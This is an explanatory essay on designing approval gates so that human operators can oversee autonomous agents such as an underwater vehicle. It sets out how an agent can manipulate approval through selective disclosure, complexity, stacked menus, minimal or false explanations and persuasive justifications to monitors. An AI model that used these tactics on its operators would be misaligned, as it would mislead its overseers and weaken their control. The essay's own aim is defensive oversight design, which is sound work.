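It also assumes that the agent is committed to its rule. An agent free to say anything would recommend every change, and an operator who understood this would refuse them all. The agent therefore benefits from being held to a rule. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022), by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, studies cases in which the announced rule binds only with some probability. Min and Ederer combine that idea with their detector. In the example here, with no detector, the operator has no reason to follow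 the agent's recommendations unless the rule binds at least four times in seven.

A software agent may not fully meet the model's assumption of commitment. A deployed agent whose software doesn't change applies one rule to every proposal, at least until the next update, but the operator knows that rule only if someone has examined or tested it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with weaker commitment can gain no more than in their model. An agent could therefore win approval at most 60 percent of the time from a perfectly rational operator with these priors, no independent information and a 50 percent threshold, though real operators may approve more often.

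The assumption that the agent loses nothing when a proposal is refused matters a great deal. Suppose instead that it loses *k* times the value of an approval whenever a proposal is flagged. If the check catches a fraction *c* of bad changes, recommending one gains the agent 1 − *c* on average and loses it *ck*, so the agent stops recommending them once *k* exceeds (1 − *c*)/*c*. A check that catches half the bad changes deters all of them if the agent loses more by being caught than it gains from an approval. If the check catches only a tenth, the loss must be more than nine times the value of an approval. Min and Ederer leave such losses out of their model and say that including them would work largely against their result. Whether a real agent treats a refusal as a loss depends on how its developers trained it.

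An agent can care about harm and still recommend bad changes. Suppose it values an approval at 1 and loses *L* whenever the operator approves a bad change. If *L* is below 1, the agent still gains from each bad approval, so it recommends three in every seven bad changes, as before. If *L* is above 1, it recommends only good changes. An agent with *L* = 0.9 therefore recommends as many bad changes as one with *L* = 0. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that aligning the two parties' interests more closely can make the sender's best report either more or less informative.

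An agent that isn't trying to persuade anyone can produce the same figures. The underwater vehicle recommends a retreat whenever it detects pings. If 30 percent of possible retreats are good and its detector also responds in three of every seven harmless cases, half of its recommendations are bad. Unlike a persuasive agent, this vehicle won't adapt to a check, so even a weak check would give a lasting improvement.

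### When silence gives the agent away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached a much more encouraging result. In their models, the sender already has the relevant fact and can prove it, and may stay silent but cannot lie. A listener who is sceptical of silence then learns almost everything the sender knows.

Suppose a fact about each proposal is worth between 1 and 10 to the agent's case, all ten values are equally likely, and the agent can either show the value or leave it out. If every agent left it out, the operator would assume the average, 5.5, so an agent with a 6 or more would do better to show it. The operator would then take silence to mean a value from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so an agent with a 4 or a 5 would show it too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues as the average among silent agents falls to 2 and then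 to 1.5, until only an agent with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the value.

An operator at an approval gate should assume the worst about any fact missing from a proposal. If a proposal to retreat leaves out how much of the survey would go undone, the operator should assume that nearly all of it would. An agent with better news then has a reason to include it.

But this does not undo Kamenica and Gentzkow's result. The prosecutor in their example gains by choosing an investigation that leaves the right amount of doubt. They show that the outcome of their model stays the same if the sender may hide its findings, as long as whatever it reports is verifiable and the listener knows which investigation it ran. A sceptical operator can make the agent disclose what it has found, but not what it never looked for. For example, an underwater vehicle that stops at its first plausible explanation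 has no rival explanation to disclose.

Unravelling can also fail when the agent might not have the fact, as the accounting theorist Ronald Dye explained in 1985. An uninformed agent cannot prove that it is uninformed, so its silence looks the same as that of an agent hiding bad news.

In the same example, suppose the agent lacks the fact one time in five. When the agent is silent, the operator has to average over agents with nothing to report, whose proposals are worth 5.5 on average, and agents with something to hide. The process now stops early. Agents with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, the operator's best estimate for a silent agent is about 3.6, and agents with a 4 or more speak. The more often agents lack the fact, the more bad news the agents that have it can hide. If agents lack it half the time, an agent with a 4 can also stay silent, and the estimate rises to about 4.6.

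A designer can make the agent's silence less ambiguous by making its ignorance verifiable. If the agent logs what it computes and the gate automatically attaches the relevant entries, the agent can prove that it never estimated the loss to the survey. The operator can then assume the worst again about any silence without such proof. This only works if the agent cannot edit the log or skip an estimate because it expects an unfavorable result.

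Doubt about what the agent knows isn't always bad for the operator, though. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) finds that when a listener cannot verify messages, uncertainty about whether the sender is informed can sometimes leave the listener better off. Dye's problem, by contrast, concerns facts that an informed sender could prove.

### Silence and complexity in the laboratory

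Unravelling also requires people to be sceptical enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders in a simple game with receivers disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

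A gate could require the agent to report every relevant fact. The same three economists, Jin, Luca and Martin, tested a version of that rule in *Complex Disclosure* (2018). In each round of their experiment, a computer paired people at random and made one the sender and the other the receiver. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could choose how complicated to make the report. The simplest report showed the number itself. A complex one showed up to 20 numbers that added up to it. The receiver then guessed the secret number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible.

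Senders used five numbers or fewer in less than half of their reports, even in the second half of the rounds. They came to report high numbers (8 and up) simply and to hide low ones (3 or less) in long sums. In the second half, they still used long sums, of 15 numbers or more, for about a third of the numbers in between. If receivers had been sceptical enough, every sender with a number above 1 would have reported it simply, and a long sum would have been a sign of a 1.

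This worked because receivers guessed too high when senders used complexity to hide low or middling numbers. Receivers kept making this mistake even though both players learned the true number, the complexity chosen and the guess after every round. Feedback had helped receivers when senders stayed silent, but it didn't correct their guesses when senders used complexity.

Jin and colleagues traced the mistake to naivety and overconfidence. When asked for the average secret number behind complex reports, 12.6 percent of subjects guessed too high, so they had missed that senders use complexity to hide bad news. And 33.8 percent overestimated their score on an arithmetic test. Someone who quickly adds a long list and gets 7 should suspect an error, because senders rarely hide a number that high, but an overconfident person trusts the answer. In a statistical model of the guesses, naivety alone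 could not explain why receivers guessed too high for middling numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together could.

Adding numbers is very different from judging a new goal, so the percentages probably don't apply to operators. The senders also gained nothing from an accurate guess, while many agents will have some interest in a good decision. But the subjects learned the right answer after every round, which made their task easier than most operators' in one respect. An operator who approves a retreat may never learn what the vessel was. An agent can also produce ten accurate pages as easily as two sentences. A rule that only requires the truth would allow both, so the designer should also limit the length of a proposal and fix where the important figures appear.

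### When showing less is better

It would be a mistake to conclude that the operator should always see everything. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained a system to decide, case by case, whether to show a person some extra information before they made a decision. For a case with visible features *x*, they define the value of the information as

VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*),

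where *r*₀ is the average person's expected error without the information and *r*₁ is their expected error with it. The value is negative if the information tends to mislead. With a limit on how often it may show anything, the best policy picks the cases with the highest values and never shows information whose value is negative.

Nobody can observe the same person making the same decision for the first time both with and without help. Giacchetta and colleagues therefore used data in which some people had judged cases with help and others had judged the same cases without it, and trained their system to estimate both error rates.

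In one test, people had to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the extra information was a machine-learning model's prediction. Seeing the prediction lowered their average accuracy from about 79 percent to 76 percent. When the system could show it for up to 30 percent of the emails, accuracy rose to about 81 percent. A simpler policy, which showed the prediction for the hardest emails, never beat showing nothing, so the available help is not necessarily useful just because a case is hard.

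Another test used noisy photographs, and the extra information was a short list of likely labels. Here, showing the list to everyone every time raised accuracy from about 77 to 85 percent. The learned policy reached about 86 percent at its best, so choosing carefully added little.

These results come from replaying decisions that people had already made. Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two studies with 545 new participants, each of whom classified 20 items. Some participants chose when to ask for help, while the learned policy determined when others received it. On the photographs, the policy's group was right 80 percent of the time and the group that chose was right 77 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference. On the emails, the figures were 82 and 83 percent, and the difference was not significant. People followed advice on the emails 85 percent of the time when it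 arrived unrequested and 96 percent of the time when they had asked for it, which may be why the policy didn't help. Neither study had a group that saw everything, so the evidence that selection works better than full disclosure comes only from the replayed decisions.

The study shows that leaving information out can be in the operator's interest. However, Giacchetta and colleagues built their policy to reduce the person's errors, and they could check it against correct answers. An agent that wanted approval could use a similar method to estimate which information makes a refusal more likely, and withhold it. Their policy also decided only whether to show a fixed piece of information, whereas an agent writing a proposal composes the information itself and chooses which options to describe.

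A designer who wants shorter proposals should therefore choose what to leave out by testing how well operators decide with and without it, rather than leave the choice to the agent. The operator should still be able to open whatever the gate leaves out. Under such a rule, the operator also has no reason to read an omission as bad news, because the agent didn't choose it.

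## Check who chose the options

An operator can understand every fact in a proposal and still approve a poor goal if a better one was not among the options presented. Judging an approval therefore requires knowing who chose those options and what the operator could have chosen instead.

### From every option to one

Human-factors researchers have been grading this since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and they set out ten levels of automation. At the first level the human does everything, and at the tenth the computer decides everything and ignores the human. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens reworded the scale in 2000, and the middle of their version describes a shrinking menu:

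| Level | What the computer does | What the operator's response can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The operator preferred this option to all the others |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The operator preferred it to the others on the menu |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The operator thought it worth carrying out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | The operator thought it no worse than refusing |
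| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in time | The operator accepted it, or did not react in time |

An approval gate that presents a single proposal is at level 5, where one click from the operator is enough for it to go ahead. At level 4, the operator still has to carry out the suggestion, which gives them some chance to do something else.

Level 2 is rarely practical. An underwater vehicle could head in any direction, at any depth, for any length of time, and no operator could rank all the combinations, so somebody has to narrow them down. If the vehicle does this and offers three safe points to retreat to, the operator can still only retreat or carry on as before.

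*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. The paper lists how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open question. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to help sort companies' agents by risk. Because the approver level is defined by when the agent has to ask, a company could truthfully put its agent at that level whether the approver sees one option or ten.

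### An offer just good enough to accept

In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal worked out how much power comes with writing the only proposal. In their agenda-setter model, an official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a level of public spending, and voters say yes or no. Only the official can make a proposal, and if voters say no, spending goes to a fixed fallback level.

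Suppose that the underwater vehicle is in the official's place, and that it wants to follow an unidentified vessel for as long as it can. The operator would spend 50 percent of the battery on tracking the vessel, and the current plan spends 20 percent. The operator dislikes spending too much and spending too little equally, so the loss from spending *x* percent is |*x* − 50|. The current plan has a loss of 30. The operator accepts any proposal that does no worse:

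|*x* − 50| ≤ 30, so 20 ≤ *x* ≤ 80.

The vehicle proposes 80 percent and the operator approves. (If an indifferent operator might refuse, the vehicle can propose 79.) The operator would also have approved 50 or 60, but would have refused 85. The approval therefore shows only that the new goal is no worse than spending 20 percent, and it is no better, since both have a loss of 30. The vehicle can get this result even if every figure in its proposal is true and it leaves out no evidence.

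More generally, if the operator's ideal is *m* and the current plan spends *q*, which is less than *m*, the vehicle can get approval for anything up to 2*m* − *q*. This limit is higher when the current plan is worse. The operator would accept up to 95 percent if the current plan spent only 5, but no more than 60 if it spent 40. The operator's beliefs about the current plan have the same effect, so an operator who wrongly thinks it spends 10 percent will accept up to 90.

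Giving the operator more options doesn't help if the vehicle chooses all of them. It could offer 10, 80 and 95 percent, which have losses of 40, 30 and 45. The operator would choose 80, and the log would show that they had picked the best of three.

One option from the operator makes a large difference. If the operator adds 45 percent to the menu, they can get a loss of 5 without the vehicle's proposal, so they accept only figures from 45 to 55, and the vehicle does best by proposing 55. Even a poor option helps, since adding 30 percent would lower the highest figure the vehicle can get approved from 80 to 70.

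The limit of 80 assumes that each point above 50 hurts the operator as much as each point below it. If each point above hurt twice as much, perhaps because a vehicle with a flat battery may never return, the limit would be 65. The result also assumes that the operator can only accept or reject the offer. An operator who could reply "yes, but only 50 percent" would get their ideal every time.

But that ideal reflects only what the operator knows. The vehicle may have detected something in the vessel's engine noise that would persuade a fully informed operator to spend 80 percent. Then replacing 80 with 50 would make the decision worse. The approval alone doesn't show whether the vehicle is asking for as much as the operator will accept or has good reason to ask for more.

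### Thirty pilots and a poor suggestion

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know what they want but can't propose options. Real operators often work out what they want while looking at the options, and some can propose their own. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tests how a computer's suggestions affect people in that position.

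They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to decide what an aircraft should do when storms lay across its route. Each pilot used one of three planning tools, with ten pilots to a tool:

- With the first, the pilot sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel, arrival time and recommended altitudes.
- The second added a way to request suggestions. The pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer found the shortest route within them.
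- The third had all of these functions and also displayed a suggested route automatically at the start of each case.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed to make the computer suggest a poor route. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and the computer treated the weather forecast as certain. With its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown and merged. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this suggestion chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could request suggestions and one of the ten who had to sketch their own routes.

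Smith, McCoy and colleagues call this a fourfold increase in their longer report of the study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. The difference is three pilots. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large between two groups of ten would occur about 30 percent of the time if the tools had no effect.

The first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, gives firmer evidence that suggestions change what people choose. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Eighteen of the 20 who could get suggestions took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm, but only two of the ten sketchers did. Six other sketchers stayed further away. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, although Layton and colleagues considered all the routes reasonable.

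Layton and colleagues think this happened because sketching made the pilots build a route one leg at a time. To choose the leg that turned back towards the destination, they zoomed in, saw how close it came to the storm, and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and concluded it was fine. The researchers hadn't predicted this result, and they admit they had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as those pilots did.

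Suggestions also helped. On the flight from Oakland to Joliet, the gap south of the storm looked easier but had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three sketchers never looked at the wind map. None of the ten pilots who automatically received a suggestion went south. An organisation that banned suggestions because of the Cheyenne flight would lose this benefit.

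### How people who check can still accept a bad option

The pilots who took the eastern route do not seem to have trusted the computer blindly. On the Cheyenne flight, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes on both sides of the weather in detail, compared with only five of the sketchers and three of those who could request suggestions.

Several pilots noted the computer's suggested eastern route and produced a western one for comparison. They rejected the western route only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They saw no other plausible option, so they took the computer's suggestion without applying the same test to it or considering how the storms on either side of it might develop.

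One of these pilots had sketched the western route himself. In the interview afterwards, he said he preferred it to the route he had chosen. A log would have correctly recorded that he considered an alternative and then approved the suggestion, but his approval doesn't show which route he thought better on reflection.

Suggestions aren't the only cause of such mistakes. The sketcher who chose the eastern route decided on one leg at a time and never compared the two sides as a whole. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher flew east around the entire storm, using 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed.

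*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both groups and reports that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can affect how they assess the situation, as well as how they compare solutions. So an operator who adds an option after reading the agent's proposal may already be thinking about the problem in the agent's terms.

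### Does it help to think first?

One possible remedy is to have the operator think about the decision before seeing the proposal. The pilots' results don't test this directly, because the sketchers never received a suggestion. The closest comparison is the ten pilots who could study the weather before requesting a suggestion, and three of them still took the eastern route.

Hayes, Larson and Ravinder (*Weasel*) tested the remedy with 18 members of the US armed forces. Their planning tool lists the ways an enemy might arrange its forces, given the user's assumptions about the enemy's position, resources and behaviour. In one of three scenarios, the list left out every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the possible approaches.

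Each planner used three procedures, one for each scenario. In two of them, the planner made a list by hand before seeing the tool's. In the other, the tool's list came first. Independent evaluators then scored the final lists.

Hayes and colleagues count five planners who repeated the tool's mistake by leaving out the same arrangements, although they also give the number as three. Four of the five had made their own list before seeing the tool's, and three were experts. Planners made their own list first in two of the three procedures, so one would expect about three or four of the five to have done so if the order made no difference. The result therefore isn't evidence that making a list first does harm, but it doesn't support it as a remedy either.

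Planners still scored higher overall with the tool's help, mostly because the less experienced ones improved. Average scores didn't fall even in the scenario with the incomplete list. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky suggestion like the pilots' eastern route, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess.

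A different approach is to help people think all along. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, describe a system that helps pilots evaluate their surroundings continuously, even during normal flight, and gives no recommendations, to avoid biasing them. They think the system might be able to add recommendations in an emergency, because the pilots would already be engaged with the problem. An underwater vehicle could similarly send regular reports of nearby traffic and battery use even when nothing is wrong. This would take up the operator's attention and the vehicle's radio time, and a vehicle that has to surface to transmit would also lose survey time.

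### Fill the menu

Every list of options should include the current goal, with the same kinds of figures as the proposal. An operator who can see that the current plan uses 20 percent of the battery won't approve one that uses 90 percent while believing that the current plan uses 10. Including the current goal takes little effort, but it may make operators too cautious. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people tend to favour an option when it is labelled as the status quo.

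The proposal should also list the options the agent rejected, with a reason for each, so that the operator can disagree with the reasons. If the vehicle rejected a closer look at the vessel because it would take 20 minutes, an operator with 20 minutes to spare can overrule it. However, the agent must first have worked out some alternatives, and the vehicle that Aha describes planned only for its top-priority goal. The designer has to provide for the extra computation, and the operator has more to read.

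An agent that chooses which rejected options to show can also fill the menu with bad ones, like the 10 and 95 percent above. As a safeguard, the designer can fix the kinds of option every menu must cover. Layton and colleagues suggest that a flight planner could show the best route on each side of a storm, and speculate that having to choose between them would make pilots look at the critical data. For the vehicle, the required kinds might be continuing, retreating, investigating and asking someone else to identify the vessel. Layton and colleagues warn that people may fixate on whatever set they see and miss a better option outside it. A fixed list would have the same weakness in a situation its designer didn't foresee.

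The evidence for making the operator think first is weak, and a delay could be dangerous when a hostile vessel is approaching. But much of the thinking can happen before the mission. At the briefing, the operator could write down how much of the battery they would use to track an unidentified vessel, and the gate could display that figure beside the vehicle's proposal. If the operator wrote 50% and then approves 80%, they can record what changed their mind. The earlier figure may be out of date, so the operator should consider it but be free to depart from it.

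Finally, the operator should be able to add or adjust an option. The last of the pilots' cases, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, shows why this may be needed even when the options are well chosen. The northern route around an isolated storm saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, but the storm was drifting that way. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues see no objective way to judge who was right, because people can reasonably differ over how much fuel a wider margin from the storm is worth. An agent that has to guess the operator's preference will sometimes leave out the option the operator wants.

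People may find it easier to adjust a goal than to follow a planner's search for a way to achieve it. In *Planning as Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation* (2005), Michael Cox and Chen Zhang compared two planning interfaces. One presented planning as a search through possible actions. The other presented it as goal manipulation, in which users changed their goals to fit the resources they had. People achieved more of their goals with the second interface. This suggests that it could be useful for a gate to let the operator change 80 percent to 55, as well as answer yes or no. But the participants were making plans rather than approving a machine's, so the experiment doesn't show that operators would catch more bad proposals this way.

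Operators will sometimes add options that can't work, and the agent will need time to evaluate them. Operators will also usually rely on the agent's figures to compare their own option with its proposal. The pilot who sketched the western route, for example, rejected it because of the tool's turbulence display. The same criteria should therefore apply to the operator's option and the agent's.

For the battery decision, the screen might show:

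> **Current goal:** Continue the survey. Tracking uses 20 percent of the battery.
>
> **Proposed:** Track the vessel with 80 percent. The survey stops today.
>
> **Rejected by the vehicle:** Track it with 50 percent. Contact would probably end before the vessel reaches port.
>
> **Rejected by the vehicle:** Ask the coastguard to identify it. A reply could take an hour.
>
> **Your figure at the briefing:** 50 percent.
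>
> **Add or change an option:** ______

An operator who needs to answer in ten seconds can't use all of this. For urgent changes, the gate could show only the current goal, the proposal and the briefing figure, and keep the rest one tap away. The log should record which version the operator saw and who wrote each option, because the operator's choice of one option out of four means much less if the vehicle wrote all four.

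## Check the account of consequences and reasons

A menu can include every sensible option and contain nothing false, yet still mislead the operator if the agent is selective about the consequences it lists. One established method of explaining plans works by choosing which facts to leave out, and it shows how little an agent has to disclose for its plan to look best.

### Just enough facts

A plan often puzzles people because their model of the task differs from the agent's. A model lists the starting state, the goal, and each available action with its cost, preconditions and effects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that the agent should correct the person's model until the plan makes sense in it.

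Write *C*(π, *M*) for the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) for the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The agent's plan is the cheapest in its own model. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns the operator's model into a new model *M′*, and each correction must bring it closer to the agent's. The explanation is complete if

*C*(π, *M′*) = *C*\*(*M′*).

An explanation is therefore "complete" if the operator can no longer find a better plan than the agent's, even if the agent has left out a great deal. A minimally complete explanation is the shortest complete explanation.

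Suppose the underwater vehicle wants to retreat, and that both sides measure cost in hours of delay to the survey. The operator thinks that continuing would cause no delay and retreating would cause three hours. The vehicle knows three things that the operator doesn't:

- An unidentified vessel is heading into the survey region, and avoiding it would take 6 hours.
- A strong current on the way to the safe point would add 4 hours to a retreat.
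- The same current also crosses the survey region and would add 2 hours to the survey.

| What the operator knows | Delay from continuing | Delay from retreating | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these facts | 0 | 3 | Continuing |
| The vessel | 6 | 3 | Retreating |
| The vessel and the current on the way to the safe point | 6 | 7 | Continuing |
| All three facts | 8 | 7 | Retreating |

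The minimally complete explanation mentions only the vessel. An operator who later learned about the current on the route to the safe point would think the vehicle had made a mistake.

Chakraborti and colleagues describe the same problem with a real robot, the Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A person who learns only that the arm must be tucked in will accept the robot's plan. If they then learn that the robot must also crouch, they will expect an extra step, because they don't know that tucking in the arm also makes it crouch.

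To prevent such reversals, Chakraborti and colleagues define a monotonic explanation, which stays complete whatever else the person learns from the agent's model. The shortest one for the vehicle includes the vessel and the current in the survey region. It leaves out the current on the way to the safe point, so the operator thinks that retreating saves five hours when it saves one. An operator who would accept an extra hour's delay to keep the vehicle where it is would then approve a retreat they should refuse.

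Explanations are best kept short because people find long ones harder to use. In tests on block-stacking problems, the planner's and the person's models differed in ten ways, but the minimally complete explanations needed only two or three corrections. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a 2026 review, reports that people in user studies understood such explanations and believed they were necessary. But understanding the facts on the screen doesn't help an operator notice the missing ones.

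The method also assumes that the agent knows what the person believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, and uses a language model to estimate how the person's beliefs differ from the robot's. If the vehicle wrongly estimates that the operator knows about the current, that error alone will cause it to leave the current out.

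### The same search can mislead

Suppose the current doesn't reach the survey region after all. Continuing would cause 6 hours of delay and retreating would cause 7, so the vehicle should continue. The original method could not justify a retreat here, because it explains only plans that are optimal in the agent's model.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* shows that without that requirement, the search looks for any model in which the agent's plan seems optimal to the person. For the vehicle, it would find the same one-fact explanation as before, that a vessel is heading into the survey region. The operator would get the same true message whether retreating was the better or worse option, so their approval cannot establish which it was.

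The search can also produce falsehoods. Chakraborti and Kambhampati imagine a robot that takes a roundabout route through a damaged building to photograph a swimming pool. The shortest true explanation is that there is rubble in two places. The robot could instead justify the route with a single false report, either that a particular door doesn't exist or that rubble blocks it.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that somebody would have to program a planner to lie like this, because the original method allows only corrections that match the agent's own model. They make an exception for omissions that result from keeping an explanation short, so designers have to guard against omissions even in an agent that nobody built to deceive. A language model that writes its own justification is different because its sentences don't have to match any explicit model of the task.

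### When people accept it

*(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019) asked 147 online participants about a search-and-rescue team in a building after an earthquake. One group imagined working with a human teammate, another with a robot, and the third judged how a robot treated its human teammate. In one scenario, a teammate asks about a strange route. A truthful answer would involve listing several piles of rubble, but it would be quicker to say, falsely, that a door is blocked.

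Opinion was divided, with few people in the middle. About 60 percent of those with a robot teammate approved of telling it the falsehood. Support fell when participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, unless the teammate was a robot.

Participants were much more positive about a simplified but true explanation, that two parts of the building weren't connected on the upper side of the map. Only 15 percent of those with a human teammate objected, even though the explanation didn't reflect how the planner had chosen the route. Support was about ten points higher when a robot explained itself to a human.

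These answers give little support for misleading an operator. Participants were told to assume that the falsehood served its purpose, which an operator at an approval gate can't assume, and none of them imagined being the person misled. The survey suggests, however, that many people will accept a simplification if it is true. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and that schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's.

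A simplification can still omit something the person was entitled to know. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which Britain's highest court held a surgeon liable for not warning a patient of a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would never have had the operation.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short and that people value them differently. An agent that chose among them by how often operators said yes would be selecting for approval, even if every explanation were true.

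### A harmless step that completes a forbidden task

Software agents often ask for permission one step at a time, but an important consequence may depend on several steps together. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Raw invoice rows end up in a file, report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

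Goal changes can add up in the same way. Suppose the underwater vehicle starts with a full battery, needs 60 percent of it for the survey, and asks for three detours that use 15 percent each. Any one detour would leave enough charge for the survey, but if the operator approves all three, the vehicle can't finish the survey.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, to make such consequences visible. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs each step and which existing files the agent used to make each new one. Before an important action, a monitor combines this history with the pending step and compares the result with the user's instruction. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if evidence is missing, "unknown".

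The screen quotes the user's instruction word for word, shows exactly what the agent is about to do, and states the combined consequence in a sentence or two, without giving a verdict. For the invoices, it shows that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send the attachment to the auditor. The user can open the recorded events behind that statement.

In the study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, using one of four screens. The likelihood ratio again measures how much evidence an approval gives:

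| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Likelihood ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

If only 30 percent of requests were good, a request approved with the short description would have a 42 percent chance of being good, and one approved with the ledger would have a 60 percent chance. The ledger is a real improvement, but an organisation that relied on it alone would still approve many bad requests.

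Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence in either form. The ledger and the full log contained the same facts, and after adjustment, people using the ledger approved bad requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people using the log. The 95 percent interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often, so the ledger may have had no advantage. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

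The volunteers always saw correct statements of the consequences. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could make people rely on it too much, and they recommend testing whether people would notice the error. In a separate test, their monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 86 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20 percent when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. A gate for goal changes therefore needs a running record of every change the operator has already approved.

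It may also help to ask about the whole plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of single permission requests, though most of the single requests are probably routine.

### An approval screen the agent does not write

The ledger's monitor never reads the agent's account of what it has done. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design that also keeps the agent's account out of the main part of the approval screen. The design is modeled on European payment rules, which tie the code for a remote payment to the amount and payee that the payer sees, so that changing either one invalidates the code.

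In their design, the agent sends each request to a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway converts the request into a standard description of its effect, including the type of action, all its details, and every recipient, file or account it would affect. It generates the approval screen from this description and shows it on the user's phone. The user's approval digitally signs that exact description, and the gateway then carries out the stored action. If the agent returns with different details, the gateway runs nothing. The agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

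This is called effect binding. It ensures that the action the user approved is the one that happens, but it can't ensure that the user understood that action. For the underwater vehicle, a bound approval would cover one retreat to a named safe point by a stated route.

Kodathala and colleagues tested the screen with 15 language models acting as approvers, since some companies already let models approve an agent's actions. The models judged 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones. They refused 30 percent of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98 percent when they saw the generated screen. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out a second recipient. All 15 models approved the email from the description but refused it when the screen listed both recipients.

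The models also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests on the generated screen, compared with none from the description. In 88 of these 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had put in the messages. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

Even with the placeholder refusals included, the likelihood ratio rose from about 1.4 to about 40. The second figure is imprecise because the models approved so few bad requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested no human approvers, so neither figure applies to people.

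### What the agent's own justification adds

Once the models could see the generated screen, removing the agent's explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The researchers also simulated an approver that believes whatever the agent writes. It approved 54 percent of bad actions when the screen included the explanation, the same as when it saw only the agent's description, and 5 percent when the explanation was removed. The researchers assumed this credulity, so these figures show only what could happen if a real approver reads the explanation and skips the rest.

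Other evidence gives more reason for caution. Kodathala and colleagues cite a 2025 poster by Jennifer Za and colleagues, in which agents' justifications made AI monitors approve more actions that broke the rules. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model approver that sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the agent's own words. Adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the approver worse at catching overreach. Anthropic doesn't report the effect of the agent's messages alone, so the results of its actions may have caused some of the decline.

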